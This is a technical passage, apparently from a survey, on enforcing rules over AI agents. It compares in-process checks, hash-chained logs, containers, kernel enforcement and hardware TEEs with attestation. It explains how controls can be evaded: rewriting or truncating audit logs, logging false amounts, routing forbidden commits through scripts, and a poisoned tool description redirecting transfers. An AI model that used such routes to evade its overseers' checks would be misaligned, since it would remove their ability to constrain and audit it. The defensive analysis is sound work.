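This is a legitimate way to define a test, but the score doesn't cover runtime attackers. The test included no attempts to change the scanner, skip the check or alter the comparison program. Metere reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.00 for the detection rate on the 200 adversarial silent-failure samples. The corresponding interval for runtime attacks is 0 to 1, because there were no trials. Metere's larger run of 80,000 samples doesn't narrow that interval, because those samples were also text-based or came from the test program.

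The argument from shared privilege is a better predictor than the score. The scanner's patterns and the code that applies them are in the host process's memory, so an attacker who controls that process can change them. Even a pattern that recognises every known secret key is useless if no code applies it.

The score has limits even for text. The test program generated its adversarial messages from the same patterns that enclawed looks for, so Metere says the result shows coverage of those patterns, not an ability to generalise. Metere also asked ten language models to write adversarial messages, and enclawed again scored 1.000 for every model that produced enough usable samples.

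But this score counted only messages that either enclawed or a separate classifier recognised as adversarial, so adversarial messages that both missed did not lower it. Metere later added five patterns to the scanner and repeated the silent-failure test with four models. The number of messages caught rose by 14.6% overall, and from 38 to 61 out of 100 for one model, while the detection rate stayed at 1.000. Metere calls the earlier omissions "coverage gaps, not missed catches".

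Other designs also assume that some components are safe from attack, and the choice of components affects which attacks they can stop. *SecureClaw* (2026) treats the whole agent runtime as untrusted and trusts a gateway, a data store, a policy engine and an executor, which carries out approved actions. The executor requires an authorization with a valid MAC from the policy service, so an attacker who controls the agent's process gains nothing by changing a decision there. The argument from shared privilege applies to SecureClaw only if the attacker can reach one of the trusted components.

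### Hash-chained logs

Makers of software controls often answer the threat of log tampering with a *hash chain*. Each log entry includes a hash that depends on the entry before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Enclawed builds its log this way, and Microsoft says its toolkit keeps append-only, hash-chained logs.

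Suppose the payment log has three records, showing approvals for $480, $5,000 and $120 in that order. If someone deletes the $5,000 record, a verifier will notice because the hash in the $120 record no longer matches what comes before it. But the verifier can't detect the deletion of the $120 record this way, because no later record depends on it and the remaining two still form a valid chain.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, tested how well a bare hash chain detects deleted log records. The architecture has one "plane" that makes policy decisions and four that carry them out through an organization's network, identity, endpoint and data controls. Tallam built the core of the policy engine and ran 2,000 trials, each deleting one record from a random position in a log. The bare hash chain detected 88.2% of the deletions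 and missed only those that removed the end of the chain.

Tallam then added a periodic attestation of the chain's head, which is a signed statement of its latest hash. This exposed a missing final record, because the shortened log did not match the signed hash, and detection rose to 2,000 out of 2,000.

The 88.2% detection rate is a poor guide to how a real attack would fare, because it measures random deletions and depends on the length of the log. A bare chain misses a deletion only when the last record is removed. If one of N records is deleted at random, the chance of that is 1/N, so a miss rate of 11.8% implies logs of only about eight or nine records. With 1,000 records, the chain would catch 99.9% of random deletions. But attackers want to remove the records of what they have just done, which are at the end of the log, where a bare chain cannot detect deletions. Metere gives the same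 warning about enclawed, whose on-disk chain cannot reveal missing records at the end, and advises organizations to send their records to a separate system or to storage that nobody can overwrite.

The trials also left out two kinds of tampering that runtime access makes possible. One is rewriting the hash chain. SHA-256 uses no secret, so someone who can write to the file can change a record and recompute every later hash. The altered chain is internally consistent, so only a hash saved elsewhere will expose it. Tallam's design makes this harder by having the policy engine sign each record, but an attacker who obtains the signing key can sign the altered records. Tallam acknowledges this, and also that an attacker who can suppress the periodic attestation can defeat the log.

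An attacker who controls the enforcement point can also write false records, for example by approving a $5,000 payment and logging it as $480. The record enters the chain, the engine signs it, and the attested head covers it. Every check succeeds because nobody has altered the record since the program wrote it.

Tallam assumes that the policy engine is trustworthy and says that its compromise "would be catastrophic", but suggests a way to detect it. The engine always gives the same decision for the same inputs, so an auditor can repeat each decision from the recorded policy and facts and look for discrepancies. This would catch an engine that recorded a $5,000 payment without an approval and allowed it anyway, but not one that falsely recorded the amount as $480, because the auditor would use the false amount and reach the same decision.

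To discover the lie, the auditor needs evidence the attacker doesn't control, such as the bank's statement, which would show a $5,000 payment missing from the log. Enclawed similarly compares logged actions with actual changes, but this check would be much stronger if an outside party ran it with data from the bank. The toolkit's log can't replace such a comparison because, as Microsoft explains, it records what an agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, but doesn't verify what happened in the outside world.

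A hash chain with its head stored elsewhere can still preserve the record from before an attack. *Airlock* (2026), a sandbox for AI agents with its enforcement point in a separate virtual machine, offers this guarantee. If an attacker compromises that machine, log entries from before the compromise should remain intact, but the sandbox can no longer enforce its rules, protect credentials or keep reliable logs. An investigator could use the earlier entries to reconstruct how the attack began, but would need other evidence to establish when it began, since the log doesn't mark where the reliable entries end.

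### Obfuscation and self-checks

A developer might reply that attackers need to find the key and the check before they can tamper with them. *Obfuscation* makes a program hard to understand, for instance by scrambling its code or splitting a key into scattered pieces. A *self-check* is code that inspects the program for changes and stops it if it finds any.

As a simple form of self-protection, Enclawed replaces the standard functions for opening network connections with guarded versions that allow only approved destinations. Metere's tests during development showed that a hostile plug-in could replace the guarded versions with its own. Metere then froze them, so any attempt to reassign them causes an error. The tests also showed that code could replace the keys used to verify plug-ins with an attacker's keys, so Enclawed now locks the verification keys after startup.

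These fixes are worthwhile because they stop a plug-in that is written in JavaScript, the language enclawed runs on, and can do only what the language permits. In this case, the language runtime acts as a software boundary. Metere states that the network guards do not cover native code running beneath the JavaScript layer, other programs the process starts, or memory shared with other software on the machine. For high-security use, Metere says, organizations must add network controls in the operating system's kernel.

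Checks also help when they run before an attacker has process access. In strict mode, enclawed refuses to load any plug-in without a valid signature from an approved signer. A malicious plug-in that fails this check never runs, so the attacker can't use it to gain the access that would defeat the other controls. The check does not protect against a signed plug-in with a serious flaw, or against an administrator who can change enclawed itself.

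Once the attacker can change memory freely, a self-check has the same weakness as the payment check, because it is also code in memory. A second self-check could monitor the first, but the attacker can change that one too. Each layer adds work for the attacker, and a careless one may trigger an alarm, but every layer is still in memory the attacker can change.

Even if obfuscation hid the bank key perfectly, the program would still have to sign payments, and an attacker who controls the process could use the signing code as it is. Hiding the key would prevent the attacker from signing payments on another computer, but not from signing a fraudulent $5,000 payment on this one.

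Obfuscation mostly delays an attacker. If extracting a key takes a month and the company replaces it every week, the stolen key will be useless by the time the attacker has it. The company can reasonably count this delay as protection against theft. It is less useful to a regulator who suspects the company itself, because the company has the original source code and may not need to extract anything.

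## What is gained by moving the enforcement point to another process, kernel or virtual machine?

An enforcement point that shares the agent's memory is easy to defeat. Instead of using a hardware TEE, developers can move the enforcement point into a separate process, into the kernel (the privileged core of the operating system) or behind a hypervisor. The processor enforces these boundaries, but software configures them, and whoever controls that software can remove them.

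| Location of the enforcement point | Access levels it withstands | Who still has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | Content | Everyone whose code runs in that process, the system's administrators and whoever runs the host |
| A separate process or container | Content and process | The system's administrators and whoever runs the host |
| The kernel | Content and process | The system's administrators and whoever runs the host |
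| An enclave or virtual machine behind a hypervisor | Content, process and administrator | Whoever runs the host |

Moving the enforcement point from a separate process into the kernel helps with complete mediation, because the kernel handles operations that a check on the agent's tool calls does not cover. The move does not protect against an additional access level.

### Separate processes and containers

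In the payment example, the company could put the $500 limit check and the bank key in a separate process, under a different user account from the agent's. The account needs to be different because operating systems often let a program debug the same user's other programs, which includes reading their memory. With this separation, hostile code in the agent's process could no longer change the limit or copy the key, though an administrator still could.

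A *container* also limits which files, network connections and other processes a program can reach. Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) uses containers to confine an agent's tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Under MCP, small programs called MCP servers offer functions such as reading files or fetching web pages. These servers often run on the user's machine with all the agent's privileges.

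AgentBound gives each server a manifest that lists the capabilities it needs, similar to the permission list of an Android app. When the server starts, the user narrows each capability to a specific permission, such as access to one folder or one web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container with only the approved folders and settings, and a firewall blocks all unapproved addresses. The server's code needs no changes. However, the container installs the server's package before it restricts network access, so any code that runs during installation has unrestricted access to the network.

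Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 of the most popular MCP servers and asked the maintainers of 96 to review them. The reported accuracy of 80.9% rests on only 21 answers, 17 accepting the manifest and four rejecting it, because most maintainers never replied. Better support comes from a second check, in which two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand. The generated manifests matched the handwritten ones on 787 of 816 yes-or-no entries. In 23 of the 29 mismatches, the generated manifest left out a capability, which may stop a server from working but does not give it too much access.

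The researchers also ran malicious servers inside AgentBound. It stopped their own test server from stealing a private login key. It blocked two of four attacks from one public collection and six of ten from another. A seventh in the second collection combined several attacks, and AgentBound stopped only some of them.

The remaining attacks acted only on the model or stayed within the server's permissions. In one, a poisoned tool description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to an address it supplied. The wallet tool was allowed to make transfers, so the container would not block them. Containers can control which programs reach the bank, but the $500 limit still needs an enforcement point that reads each payment.

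The containers add little delay. Servers took roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds longer to start, and common operations such as reading a file took on average less than a millisecond longer. AgentBound's trusted computing base includes Docker (the software that runs the containers), the Linux kernel features it uses and the servers' language runtimes. AgentBound also depends on the person who approves the permissions, which is a problem if the rule is meant to restrain that person.

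### ActPlane and enforcement in the kernel

Suppose a rule forbids a coding agent from committing code (saving it to the project's history) before testing it. The agent could put the commit command in a script and run it. A check on tool calls would detect only a request to run a script. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the check in the Linux kernel, which every program must use to start another program, open a file or connect to a network.

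ActPlane uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, a privileged process loads the enforcement engine and the rules set by a higher authority, such as the user or the platform operator. The agent cannot write to either.
2. The engine attaches a label to the agent's process. Every process that the agent starts inherits the label, including scripts and the programs they start.
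3. When a labelled process attempts an operation that ActPlane monitors, the engine checks the rules. A rule can block the operation beforehand, kill the process afterwards or only send a notice.
4. ActPlane tells the agent why a rule applied, for example that it must run the tests first.
5. The agent can add rules for itself and its sub-agents while it works, but it cannot remove or weaken the rules it inherited.

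Labels also track data. A process that reads a password file acquires that file's label, and a rule can then forbid the process from connecting to the internet.

An ActPlane rule could block the payment agent and all its descendant processes from connecting to the bank, which would leave the separate enforcement process as the only route. The block would hold even if an attacker ran hostile code in the agent's process. ActPlane could not apply the $500 limit itself, because it does not inspect the contents of files or messages. The rule would have to block the connection rather than kill the process, because the process could send a payment before it was killed.

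Zheng and colleagues count only the kernel engine and the higher-authority rules as the trusted computing base. They exclude the compiler that translates rules for the kernel, arguing that its bugs weaken only the agent's own rules. This seems too generous, because the compiler also translates the rules loaded before the agent starts, so a bug could make the kernel enforce the wrong rule. They also put attacks on the kernel itself out of scope, so the security claim depends on trusting the rest of Linux and everyone with permission to load eBPF programs.

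To test ActPlane, the researchers took 38 rules from real software projects and had a coding agent produce five recorded runs for each. Two runs complied with the rule. The other three broke it directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. The researchers then replayed the runs under different controls and let the agent continue:

| Control | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant runs handled correctly, of 76 |
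|---|---|---|
| A language model that judges each tool call | 44 | 48 |
| Text patterns applied to each tool call | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane with explanations | 86 | 58 |

A violation counted as resolved only if the agent then complied, so the test partly measures how well an agent responds to advice. Without explanations, ActPlane detected 75.4% of violations but resolved few of them, because the agent did not know what to do differently. Detection is the better measure for a hostile agent. The full version of ActPlane detected 77.2% of violations, while the three controls on tool calls detected 34–40% and caught almost none of those hidden in harmless-looking files.

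Many of ActPlane's misses came from badly translated rules. When the researchers showed the translating model each missed case and let it revise the rule once, detection rose to 94.7%. They measured this on the same cases, so detection might be lower on new violations.

A second test used 361 workplace tasks designed to lead an agent into unsafe actions, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%. In the other 28, the harm was in a chat message or a file's contents, or the agent acted inside a separate service, for instance by changing its database. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it.

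With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the time to replay an agent's actions and 6.5% to the time to compile the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements, so they exclude the time spent handling violations.

These results are good evidence that kernel enforcement covers routes that checks on tool calls miss. They provide little evidence about tampering, because the tests did not include attacks on the kernel.

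### Windows VBS enclaves

A hypervisor can protect an enforcement point from the operating system's administrator. It controls a layer of memory permissions beneath the operating system, so it can hide a region of memory even from the kernel.

Windows uses this technique in virtualization-based security (VBS). As TechSpot explains, VBS runs Windows on top of Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V, which can create an environment more privileged than Windows. Microsoft (2018) introduced enclaves built on this feature. A VBS enclave sits inside an application's memory, but the hypervisor gives it a higher "virtual trust level" than the application and the ordinary Windows kernel, so neither can read it.

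Microsoft's *Everything Old Is New Again* describes VBS enclaves as protecting secrets such as encryption keys even from malicious administrators. It also warns that they create a new trust boundary, because data passes between the protected enclave and a less trusted application. If the payment enforcement point ran in a VBS enclave, it would have to treat everything the application sent it as potentially hostile, including the record of a manager's approval.

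In a comparison for its Azure SQL database service, Microsoft says that VBS enclaves guard against attacks inside the virtual machine but not against privileged accounts on the host, and that their guarantees are weaker than those of Intel SGX. But VBS enclaves are available in every Azure region at no extra cost, whereas the SGX option needed special machines with at most 40 physical cores.

Microsoft calls a VBS enclave a "software-based trusted execution environment". It is stronger than a simulated enclave because the processor enforces the hypervisor's memory permissions. But a company that runs its own servers also controls the hypervisor, so it could read the bank key.

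### AWS Nitro Enclaves

AWS Nitro Enclaves apply the same idea to rented cloud servers. The Nitro hypervisor takes processor cores and memory from a customer's virtual server, known as the *parent instance*, and assigns them to a separate virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. This enclave has no disk, no outside network connection and no way for anyone to log in. It communicates only with the parent, through a local channel. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, even the parent's root and admin users cannot access the programs or data inside.

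In *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits recommends designing for a hostile parent. It assumes that the attacker controls the parent's kernel and that the hypervisor behaves correctly. It advises developers to treat a breach of any program in the enclave as a breach of the whole enclave.

The payment enforcement point would benefit from this design, but if the company limits the daily total, the enclave needs a reliable clock and a way to protect the running total. The hypervisor provides a clock that the parent's administrator cannot change. The total is harder to protect because an enclave loses its data when it stops, the parent can stop it at any time, and Nitro has no built-in sealing. An administrator could therefore reset the total by restarting the enclave. Storing an encrypted total on the parent would not fully solve this, because the administrator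 could supply an old copy. The company would need to keep the total somewhere the administrator does not control, such as at the bank.

The local channel can also be slow. Lutsch, Franck and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of AWS Nitro Enclaves for Database Workloads*, found that the Redis database ran as fast inside an enclave as outside when its clients were inside too. When the clients were outside, throughput fell by up to 92.5% and delays grew by up to 20 times. The slowdown would go unnoticed at a company that makes a few payments a minute, but it might hold up a filter that checks a large volume of model output.

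All of this depends on trusting AWS. The hypervisor sets the memory boundary and, according to AWS, also produces the signed attestation document. Lutsch and colleagues point out that AWS could, in theory, install a modified hypervisor or firmware and copy an enclave's memory. Nitro Enclaves do not encrypt memory themselves, though they can use the server processor's encryption.

### The dispute over whether Nitro is a hardware TEE

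AWS's *Confidential computing* defines the term as using specialised hardware and firmware to protect code and data from outside access during processing. AWS argues that Nitro meets this definition. It says Nitro protects ordinary virtual servers from AWS staff, and enclaves add protection from the customer's own staff. Nitro includes dedicated circuit boards and a security chip that checks the firmware. AWS says its staff can maintain the servers only through a restricted set of logged commands, none of which can read customer data.

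*Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) also cites contractual limits on operator access and a 2023 review in which the security firm NCC Group affirmed AWS's claims about the design. In 2026, AWS released a formally verified hypervisor component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory on servers with its Graviton5 processors. According to *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi), mathematical proofs establish that the component keeps each virtual machine's data private and unaltered. The proofs cover the main steps of starting, running and closing a virtual machine, and assume that the compiler and hardware work correctly.

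The proofs are strong evidence against accidental flaws in the verified code. But a customer who distrusts AWS also needs evidence that the server is running that code, and AWS supplies that evidence too. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, which would help them assess the design but not show what a particular server is running.

Some independent researchers accept Nitro Enclaves as TEEs. Trail of Bits describes them as similar to Intel SGX. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) includes them in its survey because the community generally considers them TEEs, although the paper finds the role of the dedicated hardware unclear.

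Others reject it because customers have to trust whoever runs the system. *SoK* (2025), a study of confidential VMs in public clouds, excludes Nitro Enclaves because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider, and the study assumes that customers should not have to trust the provider. Profian's *What is Confidential Computing?* (2022) says that Nitro fails the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition because it does not sufficiently protect applications from the system's administrators and operators. Profian had a commercial interest in the question because it sold a competing service.

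The Confidential Computing Consortium says that a data owner must trust at least two parties: whoever is responsible for the code in the TEE and the maker of the TEE hardware. AWS could argue that it makes the Nitro hardware, so Nitro adds no third party to trust. But the Consortium also lists the hypervisor and the service provider among the parties that a TEE may need to keep out. AWS runs the Nitro servers, writes the hypervisor and signs the attestation, whereas an operator offering Intel or AMD TEEs in its own cloud does not hold the chip maker's signing keys.

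A Nitro Enclave is not a hardware TEE if the term requires the processor itself to isolate and attest to the protected region, because the hypervisor does both. The label matters less to a relying party than whether AWS is a plausible adversary. A regulator who suspects a company that rents its servers from AWS may have little reason to suspect AWS of helping it cheat. The company's administrators cannot read or alter the enclave, and the company cannot sign a false attestation. The attestation would be much weaker evidence if the regulator were checking Amazon's own AI models.

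### Misbehaving agents and dishonest owners

A separate process is usually enough against a misbehaving agent if that process has its own user account and only it holds the bank key. Kernel rules or containers help where the agent could act without the key, for example by deleting files. If the agent has administrator rights on its machine, which some coding agents need to install software, the enforcement point should be behind a hypervisor or on another machine. These measures do not require a hardware TEE, and they let the company choose and change its own rules.

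ActPlane and AgentBound are unsuitable for binding the company that runs them, because its administrators could start the agent without ActPlane, load a weaker rule or approve a broader AgentBound manifest. Neither system gives a regulator hardware-backed evidence of which rules were in force. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) likewise warns that compromised cloud operators can silently bypass software defences.

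Nitro Enclaves can enforce rules on a company that rents its servers from AWS, as long as the regulator trusts AWS. They do not help when a company runs its models on its own hardware. AWS does not support them even on Outposts, the AWS equipment that customers install in their own buildings. A company that runs its own hardware controls the hypervisor, so the regulator needs isolation that the hypervisor cannot override and evidence signed with a key that the company does not hold.

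## How does a hardware TEE isolate an enforcement point and prove what it runs?

In a hardware TEE, the processor stops whoever controls the hypervisor from reading or changing the protected program's memory. It also signs evidence about that program with a key they do not hold, so they cannot forge it. They still control the rest of the machine, including when the program runs.

Intel SGX protects an enclave inside an ordinary application, while AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX protect a *confidential VM*, a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (Kisand and Randmets, 2025) compares the two Intel designs. Intel designed SGX enclaves to contain as little code as possible, and its development kit makes developers list every call that can cross the enclave boundary. A confidential VM has no such list and usually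 contains a Linux kernel and many ordinary programs, so its trusted computing base is larger and harder to audit. The $500 check would be easier to verify in an SGX enclave, but the company could move an existing enforcement point into a confidential VM without rewriting it.

### Loading and measuring the program

The machine's operator loads the enforcement point and could load an altered copy. The hardware does not prevent this, but it measures whatever the operator loads, and the operator cannot change the measurement.

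In SGX, the instructions that simulation mode imitates do this. As the operating system adds pages of code and data to the enclave, the processor itself adds their contents to the measurement.

SEV-SNP gives the job to the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how it works. The hypervisor passes it the VM's initial pages one at a time, and for each page it updates a running hash:

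dᵢ = SHA-384(dᵢ₋₁ ‖ SHA-384(pageᵢ) ‖ addressᵢ ‖ typeᵢ ‖ permissionsᵢ)

The last value of d is the measurement. It depends on the order and addresses of the pages as well as their contents. The initial pages are not secret, so the company must not put the bank key in them.

The measurement covers only what the hypervisor loads at launch, typically the VM's firmware, kernel, initial file system and boot settings. If the company keeps the $500 rule in an ordinary file on a disk that the VM opens later, an administrator could change the rule without changing the measurement. To prevent this, the company can put the rule in the measured files, or put a hash of the disk in those files and have the kernel check the disk against the hash.

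Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing services, ran into this problem with Kubernetes, a system for running containers. The company's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that two different containers in the same confidential VM had the same attestation because both started after the VM launched. Without a further check, either could have obtained the other's secrets.

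### Encrypting memory

The bank key must be unencrypted inside the processor while the enforcement point uses it. Memory chips are separate from the processor, and an attacker may be able to read their contents, so hardware TEEs encrypt data as it leaves the processor and decrypt it when it returns.

In SEV-SNP, the AMD Secure Processor generates a random key for each VM and passes it directly to the memory controller, the part of the main processor that reads and writes memory. The VM's memory requests carry a tag that identifies which key the controller should use. An attacker who uses the hypervisor to read the page containing the bank key gets only encrypted data.

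The encryption also depends on the physical address, so a block copied to a different address does not decrypt correctly. But writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Someone watching through the hypervisor could therefore notice when data changes back to an earlier value, and might work out what the program is doing. AMD lists a feature of its newer server processors called "ciphertext hiding", which keeps the hypervisor from seeing the encrypted data. Asad and colleagues say a VM's owner can require this feature for the VM to launch.

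### Checking who owns each page

Encryption alone would not protect a limit on total daily payments. In the morning, when the total is zero, an attacker who controls the hypervisor could copy the encrypted page that holds it, then restore that copy in the afternoon without decrypting anything. The enforcement point would then allow another full day's payments.

SEV-SNP prevents this with the *reverse map table* (RMP). A hypervisor normally uses page tables to translate a VM's addresses into locations in physical memory. The RMP records the reverse mapping by listing, for each 4-kilobyte page of physical memory, which VM owns the page and the VM address it belongs at. Each entry takes 16 bytes, so the table adds about 0.4% to memory use. Software cannot write to the RMP directly, and only special instructions and the AMD Secure Processor can change it.

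After translating an address, the main processor looks up the physical page in the RMP and blocks the access if the owner or the address doesn't match. It checks all writes and a VM's reads of its own private memory. It doesn't check the hypervisor's reads, because encryption already protects the contents. Devices that access memory directly go through a similar check.

In its white paper on SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) lists four attacks on the integrity of memory:

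| Attack | What the attacker does through the hypervisor | Example in the payment case | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Restores an old copy of a page | The daily total returns to zero | Only a page's owner can write to it |
| Corruption | Overwrites a page with junk | The record of approvals becomes unreadable | Only a page's owner can write to it |
| Aliasing | Maps two of the VM's addresses to one physical page | Storing an invoice overwrites the payment limit | Each physical page belongs at only one address |
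| Remapping | Switches the physical page behind an address | The program reads an outdated total | The VM must validate each page before using it |

The defence against remapping needs the VM's cooperation. Suppose the VM keeps the daily total at address A, which leads to physical page X.

1. The attacker assigns another physical page, Y, to the VM at address A. The processor always marks a newly assigned page as not validated.
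2. The attacker changes the page tables so that A leads to Y.
3. When the VM next reads A, the owner and the address are both correct, but the processor raises an exception because the VM has not validated Y.

Only the VM can validate its pages. It has already validated A, so the exception means that someone has changed the mapping, and the VM should stop. If its kernel validated A again instead, the attacker could switch between X and Y at will. The protection therefore depends partly on the VM's kernel, so the measurement has to include the kernel.

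According to AMD's summary of the guarantee, a VM that can read a private page "must always read the value it last wrote". *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, cites AMD benchmarks in which SEV-SNP reduced performance only slightly, by about 4% on a general computing test and 2% on two others.

SGX has its own table of enclave pages, which records each page's type and permissions. The processor blocks software outside the enclave, including the operating system, from reading or writing those pages.

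### Why server processors gave up freshness

These checks stop attacks by software, but not by someone who connects a device between the processor and the memory chips, because the device can change the memory directly. The first SGX processors could detect even such changes. They guaranteed *freshness*, meaning that reading memory returns the latest data written there and not an older copy.

*SecScale* (2024) describes how the processor detected tampering with enclave memory. The processor kept a counter for each block of memory and increased it whenever the block changed. Because the encryption used the counter, an old copy of the block no longer decrypted correctly. To stop an attacker from restoring the old counter too, the processor arranged the counters in a Merkle tree, in which each level protected the one below. Any change to a counter also changed the top of the tree, which was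 inside the processor. If the processor detected tampering, the whole machine stopped until someone restarted it.

The tree made large enclaves slow because more memory required more levels, and the processor might have to read a counter from every level to check a block. These processors therefore limited protected memory to 128 or 256 megabytes. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) reports that the server version of SGX, released in 2021, supports up to 512 gigabytes, which is 4,096 times as much as 128 megabytes. If each node of the tree covered eight nodes below it, protecting that much memory would take four more levels than protecting 128 megabytes.

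*Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) explains why Intel removed the tree. Storing more of the counters inside the processor would have required space that grew in proportion to the protected memory, and adding levels to the tree would have meant more memory reads. Without the tree, only a small delay for encryption remained.

Some newer Intel processors store a 28-bit check value with each 64-byte line of memory. An attacker who alters a line has about a one in 268 million chance of guessing the right value. The check value doesn't restore freshness, because an attacker with the right equipment can record a line and its check value and put both back later. *Introduction to SGX*, from Gramine, a project that helps run ordinary programs in enclaves, says that such an attacker could also keep guessing until a value works.

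Intel states that TDX does not defend against physical replay of memory, and AMD treats attacks on the memory connections of a running machine as out of scope. Someone with the right equipment and physical access to the server might therefore be able to reset the daily total by restoring old memory, though a remote administrator cannot. This weakness matters most when a rule is meant to bind the server's owner.

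### Protecting registers when control leaves the enclave

The processor regularly interrupts the protected program so that the hypervisor or operating system can do other work. At that moment, the processor's registers might hold part of the bank key or the result of comparing a payment with 500. In an ordinary VM, an attacker who controls the hypervisor could read the key or turn a refusal into an approval.

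When a VM running under SEV-SNP is interrupted, the processor saves the VM's registers in a page encrypted with the VM's key. The RMP stops the hypervisor from writing to that page, and the processor restores the registers when the VM resumes. SGX saves an enclave's registers in the enclave's memory before passing control to outside software.

A protected program still needs services from the host, such as network access. In SEV-SNP, the VM puts each request in a page shared with the hypervisor, including only the necessary information. The VM must treat the answer as potentially false. It can check some answers, such as descriptions of the processor's features, but it cannot check what the host passes on from a network or disk. The payment enforcement point therefore needs an encrypted and authenticated connection to the bank, as it would on any untrusted network.

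### The attestation as a formula

So far, only the program benefits from these protections. A relying party elsewhere also needs evidence that they are in place. In simplified form, a hardware TEE supplies this signature:

σ = Sign(s, m ‖ n ‖ H(pk))

Here m is the measurement, n is a random number from the relying party (a *nonce*), and H(pk) is a hash of a public key the program has just generated. The signing key s traces back to the hardware maker. A simulated enclave can produce a message of the same form, but an attacker with runtime access can read its signing key.

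| Part | What it prevents in the payment case |
|---|---|
| m, the measurement | An administrator passes off a program with a $50,000 limit as the approved one |
| n, the nonce | An administrator reuses a report from before the program was changed |
| H(pk), the hash of the public key | An administrator substitutes another public key and receives the secrets meant for the enclave |
| σ, the signature | Someone without the signing key invents a report |

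SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX each let the protected program add 64 bytes of its own data to a report, exactly enough for a 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte hash. The hardware signs these bytes without interpreting them, so the relying party has to trust the measured program to set them correctly. If the approved program accepted any 64 bytes from an administrator, the administrator could attach a different public key to a genuine measurement.

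A real report has other important fields, which in SEV-SNP include the firmware versions and whether the VM allows debugging. Asad and colleagues warn that a valid signature proves only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware, so the relying party still has to check the contents.

### Signing keys and certificate chains

SEV-SNP normally signs reports with a *versioned chip endorsement key* (VCEK). The AMD Secure Processor derives it from a secret built into the chip and the versions of the firmware it is running:

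VCEK = F(chip secret, firmware versions)

F is a one-way function, so each chip has a different key for each set of firmware versions, and old firmware cannot compute the key for a newer version. If AMD fixes a security flaw, a relying party can require a signature that only the corrected firmware could produce. This depends on the chip secret, which has not always stayed secret on early SEV-SNP chips.

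The relying party needs to know that a VCEK belongs to a real AMD chip. AMD's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the VCEK. The relying party checks both signatures and confirms that AMD has not revoked either certificate. Asad and colleagues advise keeping a trusted copy of the root certificate, because an attacker on the network could replace a downloaded one.

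Some cloud companies don't want customers to be able to identify individual chips. AMD lets these companies use a different signing key, whose certificate comes from AMD but does not identify the chip.

SGX produces its evidence in two stages. First, the processor creates a report and authenticates it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Nobody outside the machine can check this report, because that requires the same key. Second, an Intel program on the same machine, called the *quoting enclave*, checks the report and signs it to produce a quote. A relying party can verify the quote with certificates that lead back to Intel. It no longer has to send each quote to Intel's attestation service, because data centres can store the certificates.

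### Releasing the payment credential

An attestation does not prevent anyone from running an altered enforcement point. It becomes a means of control when something valuable depends on it, such as the bank key. Suppose a key server holds this key and a list of approved measurements. Attested key release then works as follows:

1. The key server sends a nonce to the enforcement point.
2. The enforcement point generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key in protected memory and obtains a report containing the nonce and the hash of the public key.
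3. The key server checks the certificates, signature, nonce, firmware versions and debug setting, and looks for the measurement on its list.
4. It checks that the public key matches the hash in the report, encrypts the bank key with it and sends the result.
5. The enforcement point decrypts the bank key inside the TEE and can start signing payments.

Now suppose an administrator raises the limit to $50,000 and restarts the program. The altered program runs normally and approves a $5,000 payment, but its measurement isn't on the list, so the key server doesn't send it the bank key and the bank rejects its instructions. The administrator also can't use the bank key by intercepting it on its way to the approved program, because only that program can decrypt it.

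This arrangement cannot restrain someone who controls the key server, since that person could add the altered program's measurement to the list. If the rule is meant to restrain the company itself, the bank or another outside party would have to run the server. The arrangement also fails if the company kept a copy of the bank key from before it set up the enclave.

Creating the key inside the TEE is safer than releasing it to the TEE from outside. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) mentions this alternative. The enforcement point could generate its own payment key, and the bank could register the public half after checking the attestation. If the program never exports the private half, the company has no copy to misuse.

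After a restart, the enforcement point has to recover the key. SGX can seal it to disk, and a SEV-SNP VM can obtain a suitable encryption key from the AMD Secure Processor. Kisand and Randmets note that TDX has no sealing, so a program there would need to repeat attested key release.

### How Intel TDX differs

TDX also protects a whole VM from the hypervisor, but it manages memory differently. AMD lets the hypervisor control the page tables and checks the outcome against the RMP, whereas Intel gives control of the private page tables to the *TDX Module*, a program signed by Intel that runs in a special processor mode. The hypervisor has to call the module to create a VM, add memory to it or run it (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023, *Intel TDX Demystified*).

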